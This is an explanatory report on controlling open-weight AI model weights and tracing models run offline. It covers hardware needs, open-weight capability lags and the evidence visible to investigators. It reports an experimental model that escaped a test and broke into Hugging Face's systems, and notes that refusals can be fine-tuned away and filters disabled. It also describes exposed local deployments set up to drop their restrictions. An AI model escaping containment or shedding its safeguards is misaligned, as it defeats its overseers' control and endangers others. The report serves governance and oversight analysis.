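# Controlling access to AI model weights and tracing AI systems that run offline

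## Model weights, and who controls a model once it is copied

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is a file of numbers called weights. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of weights, and turns the result back into text. The weights are set during training, when a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights toward an objective chosen by the developers. The resulting values determine how the model behaves, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on model weights.

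Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, and producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training it took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A single H100 would have needed about 240 years. The trained model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes). Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, made the model small enough to run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

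Over a one-gigabit connection, that file takes about nine minutes to copy. The copy is exact and leaves the original intact. Software to run it is free, so the second holder needs only some disk space to get a working model that took the first holder 240 chip-years to produce. Bigger models make bigger files. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the largest reach terabytes, which may make an unauthorised copy somewhat easier to notice. Files of that size can still fit on a portable disk, which holds several terabytes.

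Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data barely covered. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than making a model, and NTIA expects the gap to widen. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so a holder can train it away and pass on the altered copy. OpenAI tested this kind of misuse on one model, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing it in 2025. Staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to increase its abilities in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability.

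The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a service, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The term "open-weight" implies fewer freedoms than "open source". *Unlocking the Weights*, a 2026 alert for companies from the law firm Cooley, warns that many open-weight models come with custom licences that limit commercial use, redistribution or the training of competitors. A developer can sue someone who breaches the licence, but the licence doesn't stop the model from running. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), and they are not far behind. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put their lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

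### One request, hosted and local

Suppose someone asks a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, for a program that breaks into a company's server. The user first needs an account, and for most paid services a bank card, so the provider can often connect the request to a person. A filter can check the prompt and block it before it reaches the main model. If the prompt passes, the model may still produce a refusal because of its training. Another filter can check the answer before the user receives it. The provider can also log the exchange, which helps it detect a harmful plan split into requests that each look harmless, and it can suspend the account.

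It can also change or withdraw the model for everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models worldwide after a US export order (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline, there is no account to suspend and no outside filter on the prompt or the answer. The only log is one the user chooses to keep. The one remaining safeguard is the refusal behavior trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it. Some developers publish filters alongside their weights, but anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI tells businesses that some of them will have to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted models.

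Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, so an open-weight model does not always run locally. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this managed hosting from self-hosting, which covers both rented cloud servers and the user's own hardware. Running the weights on a rented server no longer involves the model's developer, but it still involves the server's owner, who has a customer account and billing records for the user. No outside party is involved only when the model runs offline on the user's own machine.

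### Why people want local models

Many users want those steps removed for ordinary reasons. Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of open-weight models, had one in July 2026, when its security team wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by an AI agent that had broken into its systems. The team first tried commercial hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it within the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

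The case complicates the arguments on both sides. Hugging Face says it is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Keeping that model's weights closed had therefore not kept it contained.

Privacy matters most where a leak is dangerous. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes dissidents and journalists who cannot risk leaving their questions on a company's server, where governments can demand them and spies can steal them. Bank-card requirements also shut out many people who live under authoritarian rule. He grants that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the personal agents that activists need. Hospitals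 and banks have a similar but more routine confidentiality problem.

Whether running a model locally saves money depends on how much it is used. The hardware is expensive up front, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that long-term costs can be lower, and that the user keeps the same version of the model without depending on anyone else. This helps researchers, who cannot easily repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its provider has since changed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists research among the main benefits of open weights, along with outside scrutiny, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Cooley warns that a company deploying such a model also becomes responsible for security, monitoring and legal compliance, often with no provider to cover its losses.

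Another argument for open weights is that they make users less dependent on suppliers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, says open weights protect against lock-in to a single supplier. Governments can also cut off supply. After the June order, customers abroad lost trust in American hosted models, according to a commentary in Lawfare, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

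The two sides partly agree. The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic, which did not sign it, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories expect that many independent teams will find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic replies that in biology a capable model might let an attacker work quickly with widely available materials, while a defence takes years. Nobody has the evidence to settle this in general. Anthropic proposes testing every sufficiently capable model before release, which at least avoids assuming the answer.

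### Release, sharing, theft and service

Public debate often runs together four situations that leave the developer with very different powers.

| Situation | Who holds the weights | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | The developer and any host it chooses | Access, for one user or for all, at once; answers already given stay out |
| Restricted sharing | Chosen partners, under contract | Future deliveries; it can demand deletion but cannot be sure of it |
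| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Its own download page; existing copies keep working |
| Theft or leak | Possibly unknown people | The security hole; it can ask platforms to remove copies they host |

Giving selected partners access to a model is different from giving them its weights. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models so that they can find and fix security flaws, but it does not hand over the weights, as The Next Web notes. Anthropic can therefore end their access at any time. When a partner receives the weights, control of the model depends on that partner's honesty and security. In March 2023, a language model that Meta had shared with researchers leaked online.

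A leak and an open release both put copies of a model beyond the developer's control, but a thief who wants an advantage has a reason to keep the copy private, while an open release is meant to spread. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. More conventional releases also spread fast. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that by August 2026 gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

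NTIA concludes that restricting availability works best for models that are not yet widely available. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is also unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone other than the developer has modified an open-weight model.

### The comparison with enriched uranium

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from nuclear arms control, which depends on counting a physical substance. To check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared material, inspects sites, monitors them remotely and takes environmental samples. It uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of a bomb cannot be ruled out. An IAEA table on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website lists this as 25 kilograms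 of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Accounting for nuclear material works because material taken from a place is then missing from it. If a plant took in 100 kilograms and can show only 75, its operator has to explain the missing 25. The accounts can also close, because under the IAEA's safeguards glossary, safeguards can end once the agency determines that material has been consumed, diluted past any relevant use, or become practicably irrecoverable.

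Model weights are harder to track than nuclear material because stealing them leaves the original file intact and running the model uses nothing up. Inspectors who watch a developer delete one copy learn nothing about copies elsewhere. Uranium enrichment can also be detected from some distance because centrifuges scatter particles, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious counterpart in AI.

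The nuclear comparison works better for training models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training to uranium enrichment and AI chips to centrifuges. Chips are physical, costly and countable, and few companies make the advanced ones. But the paper acknowledges that releasing weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Ansari points out that even chips are harder to police than uranium, because they are not radioactive and border detectors will not find them. The IAEA also works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

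The nuclear precedent can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that scholars use it for several purposes that do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. But it fails as a model for tracking finished weights as soon as someone copies them.

### Where a regulator can act

If nobody can count the copies of a model, controls have to apply at some other point between the developer's server and any harm the model does. There are seven points where they could be tried.

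1. Holding the file. The developer can guard the weights against thieves and careless insiders. This protects everything downstream, and it stops working when one copy gets out.
2. Exporting it. A government can demand a licence before weights, or access to a hosted model, go to foreigners. The rule binds companies within that government's reach.
3. Publishing and hosting it. Rules can cover the decision to release, the sites that offer downloads and the cloud companies that run models for others. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would push dangerous models underground even if it did not eliminate them. It concedes that offshore companies are another matter, and it passes over people who already have a copy.
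4. Supplying chips. Large training runs need many advanced chips and a great deal of power, both of which governments can see and restrict. A single user with a suitable machine already at home is much harder to affect.
5. Running it. Chips could in principle report or limit what they compute. Most designs aim at training, and Ansari finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference.
6. Recognising it. Traces in a model or its outputs may let investigators identify it later, even after someone has modified it. They help to assign responsibility but do not stop the model from running.
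7. Acting on its outputs. Instructions for a biological weapon are not a weapon. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists what else an attacker needs, including practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and points to controls such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These work whichever model wrote the text. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so there the equivalent job is to repair the vulnerable software before someone uses the flaw.

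## What hardware a downloaded model needs

Controls on chips can stop people running a downloaded model only if the model needs chips that few people have. Some models do, such as Kimi K3, a 2026 open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which needs a data-centre server to run at a useful speed. Other recent models run on a gaming PC. Whether a machine can run a model at a useful speed depends on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory.

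### Memory

A model runs fast only if all its weights fit in memory. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for this purpose is another word for weights. The memory it needs follows from simple arithmetic:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bits per byte = 15 gigabytes (GB), plus working memory. At 16 bits the same model takes 60 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits its weights take about 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of the largest gaming card.

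Working memory mostly holds a cache of the conversation so far. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software keeps intermediate results for every token to avoid computing them again, so longer conversations need more memory. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the largest models that two Nvidia gaming cards could hold. It allowed about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for other software. It also assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, since 4-bit files contain some extra numbers. On those assumptions, an RTX 4090 with 24 GB can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can hold one of about 40 billion.

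Models that reason at length before answering need more memory. Epoch AI notes that some produce 20,000 tokens for an average answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, though there are ways to shrink the cache.

### Quantisation

Developers usually train a model with more bits per weight than it needs to run, and someone then quantises it to use fewer. Quantisation software divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a shared scale, and rounds every weight to one of a few levels. Four bits allow 16 levels, so a block with a scale of 0.1 can have levels from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 in that block becomes 0.2. The file stores only the level number, 2, for that weight, and stores the scale once for the whole block.

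Storing each weight in fewer bits lets a larger model fit in the same memory but makes the weights less exact. A machine with 20 GB free for weights can hold 10 billion parameters at 16 bits, 20 billion at 8 bits or 40 billion at 4 bits. People who run models at home mostly choose 4 bits or a little more, because the larger model is usually better even with rounded weights.

Rounding the weights reduces numerical precision and sometimes quality, according to Lee, Li and Widder (2026) in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*. The size of the loss depends on the model and the rounding method. Epoch AI warns that going well below 4 bits per weight tends to damage the output significantly. Published test scores can also overstate how well a home copy performs, since they often come from a hosted version with more bits per weight. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an exception. The company quantised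 most of it before release, to an average of about 4.5 bits per weight over the whole file, so its published scores already reflect any loss from rounding.

### Speed, and models that use only some of their weights

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the weights from memory again. On local machines, Lee and colleagues explain, moving the weights often takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives a simple upper limit on speed for one conversation:

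Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. A high-end gaming card has a bandwidth of roughly 1,000 GB per second, so a 15 GB model can produce at most about 67 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. Ordinary PC memory has a bandwidth of roughly 100 GB per second, which limits the same model to about 7 tokens per second, close to reading speed. Real speeds are lower because the processor also has to read the cache.

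The word "active" in the rule matters because many recent models don't use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so the machine has to store all of them even though it reads only a few at a time. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 17.5 GB, but the processor reads only about 1.5 GB per token. With ordinary PC memory, this model could in principle generate 67 tokens per second, compared with fewer than 6 for a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

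Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with plenty of slow memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on a graphics card. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Amazon's Ergo as the leading American open-weight model in December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 550 GB of memory and reads 27.5 GB per token. A machine with enough ordinary memory might produce 3 or 4 tokens per second. A machine without enough could read the weights from a fast solid-state drive at about 10 GB per second and produce one token roughly every three seconds, so a thousand-word answer would take about an hour.

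A large model can still run on weak hardware, but slowly. Someone who wants one answer to one dangerous question can wait an hour for it, but an AI agent trying to break into a network would be too slow, because agents work through far more text. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed each simulated attack up to 100 million tokens in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). At 3.6 tokens per second, writing even one per cent of that would take more than three days.

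### Three classes of hardware

Models that run at a useful speed fall into three rough classes. Lee and colleagues report that a powerful enough graphics card cost about $1,600 in 2023 and closer to $3,400 in 2026. The middle row of the table uses the 2026 price to show the cost of enough 24 GB cards to hold each model with a short conversation, excluding the rest of the machine.

| Hardware | Examples, with the size of their weights at about 4 bits | Approximate cost of the chips |
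|---|---|---|
| Laptop or single graphics card | Gemma 4 31B (16 GB), Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B (18 GB) | Up to $3,400 |
| Workstation or small cluster | gpt-oss-120b (65 GB), MiniMax M2.5 (115 GB), Trinity Large (200 GB) | $14,000 to $34,000 |
| Data-centre server | GLM-5 (372 GB), Amazon Ergo (550 GB), Kimi K3 (1.4 TB) | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |

*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) gives the size of Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI. The course site Brain Drip gives the sizes of the two Chinese models, both of which use a mixture of experts. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, and GLM-5 has 744 billion, of which 40 billion are active.

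The figure for servers is rough. Data-centre AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to a November 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 chips that have 80 GB of memory each. Newer chips have more memory, and an eight-chip server can hold the whole model if each chip has well over 175 GB.

Restricting hardware sales can't control who runs the smallest models, because millions of people already own a suitable laptop or gaming card, and nobody could tell from the purchase which of them will run an AI model. A workstation costs more, but a buyer can assemble one from the same consumer parts. Only the largest models need equipment that few companies make and governments already restrict through export rules.

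Even for those models, few users have to buy a server, because they can rent one or pay a hosting company by the token. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack run cost about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosts can charge so little partly because one pass through the weights can serve many customers at once. Someone who wants no outsider to see the work still has a reason to own a server. A person planning a crime may want that privacy but may not have the several hundred thousand dollars a server costs, though a government or a large criminal organisation may well have it.

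### The software that runs the weights

Weights also need a program that loads them and does the arithmetic. On home machines that program is often llama.cpp, free software that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models. Meta's own code was written for an Nvidia graphics card. Gerganov stored the weights at 4 bits so that a 7-billion-parameter model would fit in an ordinary computer's memory and run on its processor. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio now use llama.cpp.

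Lee and colleagues studied who maintains this software. They collected 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, sorted them by the files they altered, and used email addresses and public profiles to identify the contributors' employers. In the early months, independent contributors made about 65% of the changes. By 2026 their share had fallen to about 30%, as companies and the project's core team did more of the work.

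The program can now use 17 types of hardware interface, including ones for chips from Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and China's Huawei. It also runs 104 families of models. The companies that publish those models made only 6.7% of the changes to the code that runs them, and the typical company made none. Most of the changes came from the core team and from contributors whose employers the researchers could not identify.

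In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face, where many users get their models. Lee and colleagues argue that running models at home frees users from cloud companies but leaves them dependent on whoever controls earlier steps, such as finding a model, converting its file and adding support for a new design. Hugging Face is now involved in all of these steps. The team's move is not in doubt, but the other evidence is limited, because a count of code changes measures effort, not how many people use the result, and matching contributors to employers is partly guesswork.

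Regulators would find llama.cpp a weak chokepoint. Pressure on Hugging Face might delay support for new kinds of model, which often need new code before llama.cpp can run them. But the licence lets anyone copy and change the program, and outsiders already write much of the code for new models. Installed copies also keep working offline with the models they support.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

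How much this matters depends on what downloadable models can do. One way to measure that is by how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model, whatever hardware the open-weight model needs.

Raschka did this on 3 December 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the answer depends partly on the date of the comparison. Raschka also treats small differences in score as real. He can compare only models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may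 have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Epoch AI tried to account for both the timing and the uncertainty in its May 2026 estimate. It measured the gap every day from January to late May, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and averaged the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better in a statistical test, which gave an average lag of four months. Under another reasonable definition, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks AI models can complete.

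Most of these figures probably make open-weight models look a little better than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 scores on 17 benchmarks, supports this. It put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The analysis used fewer private benchmarks than public ones and covered an earlier generation of models, so the exact numbers may no longer hold, but public benchmarks probably still understate the lag.

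There are better tests for computer attacks. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. It also had them try to carry out whole attacks by themselves in simulated company networks. The main simulation has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed.

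The short tasks are the stronger evidence, because AISI had only a few simulated networks and could not always tell why a model got stuck. The networks also had no active defenders, so they are a poor guide to success against a real company, though every model had the same advantage. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched those of a model released two months before Opus 4.6.

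Later results suggest that the gap has held fairly steady as open and closed models have both improved. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. The index is useful for following a trend but, unlike AISI's tests, merges separate skills into one number. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the gap is about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

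Together, the estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind publicly available closed models. The gap is more likely to be at the longer end of that range on tests that developers can't prepare for. There is little sign that it will close soon. Dborin had earlier forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

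### How far home hardware trails the frontier

People don't run GLM-5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo on a laptop. For someone with a single graphics card, the more useful comparison is between the best model that fits on the card and the best model anywhere. Epoch AI made this comparison in an August 2025 study of gaming cards. It fitted a trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 period and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090 period, then measured how far that line was behind the trend for the best models of any kind.

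The average lag was six to eight months on three of the four measures and about twelve months on the fourth, LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI cautioned that the practical gap might be longer because developers are especially likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The scores also came from public leaderboards and developers, which don't necessarily test the 4-bit copies that would fit on the card. On the other hand, the study left out models that run partly from a computer's ordinary memory. Counting those would shorten the gap somewhat, and mixture-of-experts models have since made running models this way more practical.

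By December 2026 Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate for home hardware, but the scores behind its May study allow a rough one. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which fits on an RTX 5090, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and slightly below OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). The small model was therefore about ten to twelve months behind, towards the long end of the 2025 range. This suggests that the gap has not closed, but it can't show whether the gap has grown, because it is a single result with a wide margin of error and Epoch AI tested the hosted version of the model.

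The lag for home hardware already includes the lag between open-weight and closed models, so adding the two would double-count. If the home-hardware lag stays at about a year, a gaming card in late 2027 will run models comparable to the best closed models of late 2026, and limits on data-centre chips will have delayed home users by about a year. The lag may grow, because a small model can store fewer facts than a large one and some abilities may need that extra capacity.

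## What can be observed when a model runs offline

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a single graphics card is using AI about a year behind the best, but few outsiders can detect this use. An investigator can look for evidence in nine main places. The evidence available there differs greatly between a hosted model, an open-weight model on a rented cloud server, and the same open-weight model running offline at home.

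| Where to look | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Local offline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Prompts, answers and times | Nothing for the developer; a hosting company may log prompts | Only what the user's own software saves |
| Account identity | The name or email the user gave | The cloud company's customer | None |
| Payment records | Subscription or usage fees | Hours rented and type of machine | One hardware purchase |
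| Network traffic | A connection to an AI company | A connection to a cloud company | One large download, or none |
| Cloud customer records | Usually the AI company, not its users | Who rented which machine, and when | None |
| Chip sales records | Who owns the data centre's chips | Who owns the data centre's chips | One graphics card among millions |
| Electricity use | A large site, not a user | A large site, not a tenant | A few hundred watts |
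| A seized device | Traces that lead to the provider | Login details that lead to the cloud company | The weights, and perhaps saved chats |
| Outputs | Text the provider can look for in its logs | Text the host can look for, if it kept logs | The text alone |

### Company records

A provider that hosts a model has the fullest record of its use because every prompt passes through the provider's computers, but it can still be wrong about who is asking. People share accounts, steal them or open them under false names. Anthropic withdrew two Claude models worldwide in June 2026 because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A card payment helps identify the customer, since a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, but the payment record doesn't show what the customer asked.

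A cloud company bills the customer who rents a server but doesn't normally inspect what that customer runs on it. The company may see eight chips in heavy use for a week without knowing whether they were running a chatbot or a weather forecast. Stricter identity checks would give cloud companies better records of who rents their servers but wouldn't cover computers at home.

A company's records of an offline model end once the user has the file and the hardware to run it. A download site may log the internet address used to download the weights, but a popular model has millions of downloads a month, and anyone can pass on a copy. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The framework acknowledges that developers can't trace misuse of public weights to a source. It suggests watching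 for abuse on comparable hosted services and inferring that people misuse downloaded models in similar ways. This can reveal a kind of misuse, but not who is responsible.

Sales records are much better for data-centre chips than for gaming cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had found the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large sites. These figures exclude gaming cards. Some proposed chips would report their own use, but the cards already in people's homes do not.

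### Network traffic

Prompts to a hosted model are normally encrypted, so the user's internet provider can see the connection to the AI company, its timing and its size, but not the text. If the model runs on a rented server, the connection looks like any other customer's connection to that cloud company. A local model needs no connection after the download, and a 65 GB model file is about the size of a large video game.

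But many people who run their own models connect them to the internet. By default, the popular program Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone. *Silent Brothers* describes a search for such machines by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and the scanning firm Censys. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China.

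When the scan queried these machines, each listed its models and what they were set up to do. About 48% could use tools, which let a model run code or operate other software, and at least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to drop its restrictions. The owners were harder to identify. For 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, the researchers could not tell what kind of network they were on. More than a third of the machines turned up only once. The scan could not reach machines that kept Ollama's default setting, so it gives no estimate of how many people run models offline.

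### Electricity

A computer with no network connection still needs power. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 270 watts for a desktop with 512 GB of memory, which is enough to hold some models that otherwise need a data-centre server. TweakTown's *Apple Mac Studio cluster* reports that this kind of machine ran DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on about 200 watts in a test. The specifications in Apple's *Mac Studio* give 480 watts for a newer version, which a gaming PC can easily draw for a whole evening.

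The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). That comes to about 876 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. Running the 270-watt desktop at full power for two hours a day would add about 16 kWh, or less than 2%. Running it day and night would add about 197 kWh, which would be noticeable on a bill but no more suspicious than running an electric heater.

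| Load | Average power | Equivalent in average US homes |
|---|---|---|
| One 270-watt desktop, always at full power | 0.27 kW | About a quarter of one |
| Level at which Sacramento's utility flagged homes | 3.8 kW | 3 |
| 16 Nvidia H100 chips, with cooling | 26 kW | About 20 |
| 20,000 H100 chips, with cooling | 32,000 kW (32 megawatts) | About 26,000 |

Sacramento's municipal utility was looking for cannabis growers, who use powerful lamps. An average home would need about ten of these desktops running continuously at full power to reach the utility's threshold. A data-centre server is easier to notice. Parshall's figures imply that a recent eight-chip server under constant heavy load draws about 18 kW, including cooling, although one that answered a single person's prompts would average much less.

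A site that draws tens of megawatts is harder to hide. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the US, such as refineries and steel mills, are large enough to hide a 32-megawatt cluster within their own consumption. Satellites can also find sites of this size, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips, by contrast, fits in a 12-metre container and can be cooled by air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

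Even a large load does not prove that a site is running AI, since cryptocurrency mines and metal smelters also draw steady power around the clock. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

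Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can learn more from its power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm of a training run in simulated power readings. Their method caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs at least two readings a second, while the smart meters at most American businesses record use every 15 minutes or hour. The method can distinguish training from inference, but it does not identify the model or its users.

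Utilities have found hidden loads much smaller than a data centre. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at thousands of sites, each drawing roughly as much as 16 AI chips. BC Hydro compared the energy it sent down each line with the energy its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison doesn't reveal someone who pays for their electricity, because the meters record what they use.

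Parshall's most encouraging result for inspectors applies only to training. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations on clusters of 16 chips hidden inside larger businesses. The training would take about 130 clusters, and roughly 235,000 American sites are big enough to hide one. By visiting fewer than 3,000 random sites a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. Running a finished model takes at most one cluster. To have the same chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites over two years, or more than 110,000 a year.

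### Seized devices and outputs

A seized computer is the best source of evidence about offline use, but the police must already suspect its owner. Unless the owner has encrypted the disk, an examiner may find the weights, the software that ran them and saved conversations. A file that exactly matches a published one is easy to identify. If the owner used a hosted model or a rented server, the examiner may also find account details, which the police can take to the company that provided it.

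The first clue is often something the model helped to produce, such as a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious software. If the criminal used a hosted model, the provider may be able to match the text to its logs. Otherwise investigators have to trace the email account, the server that sent the message or the bank account that received the money. They can identify the criminal this way without learning which model was used, or whether one was used at all.

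### Four different questions

A regulator may want to know whether a copy of a model exists, where it is running, who is running it, or which model produced a particular output. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. Download figures show that a huge number of copies of gpt-oss-120b exist, but not where they are. The Ollama scan could locate a machine on a network and list its models, but often couldn't identify the owner. For chips, the owner is often known but the location is not.

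Even knowing a suspect's name and address doesn't establish where an output came from. A suspect with Qwen on a laptop may have written a fraudulent email with ChatGPT or by hand. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a report that found incidents of generative AI use in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024. The report's compilers could identify the model only in a few cases, where the creators were open about using ChatGPT.

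Fingerprints and watermarks may sometimes identify the model, but if millions of people have a copy, identifying it does not show which of them is running it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models and their actions as a research priority. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also raises the question of what changes people have made to a model since its release.

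### Why refusals do not replace monitoring
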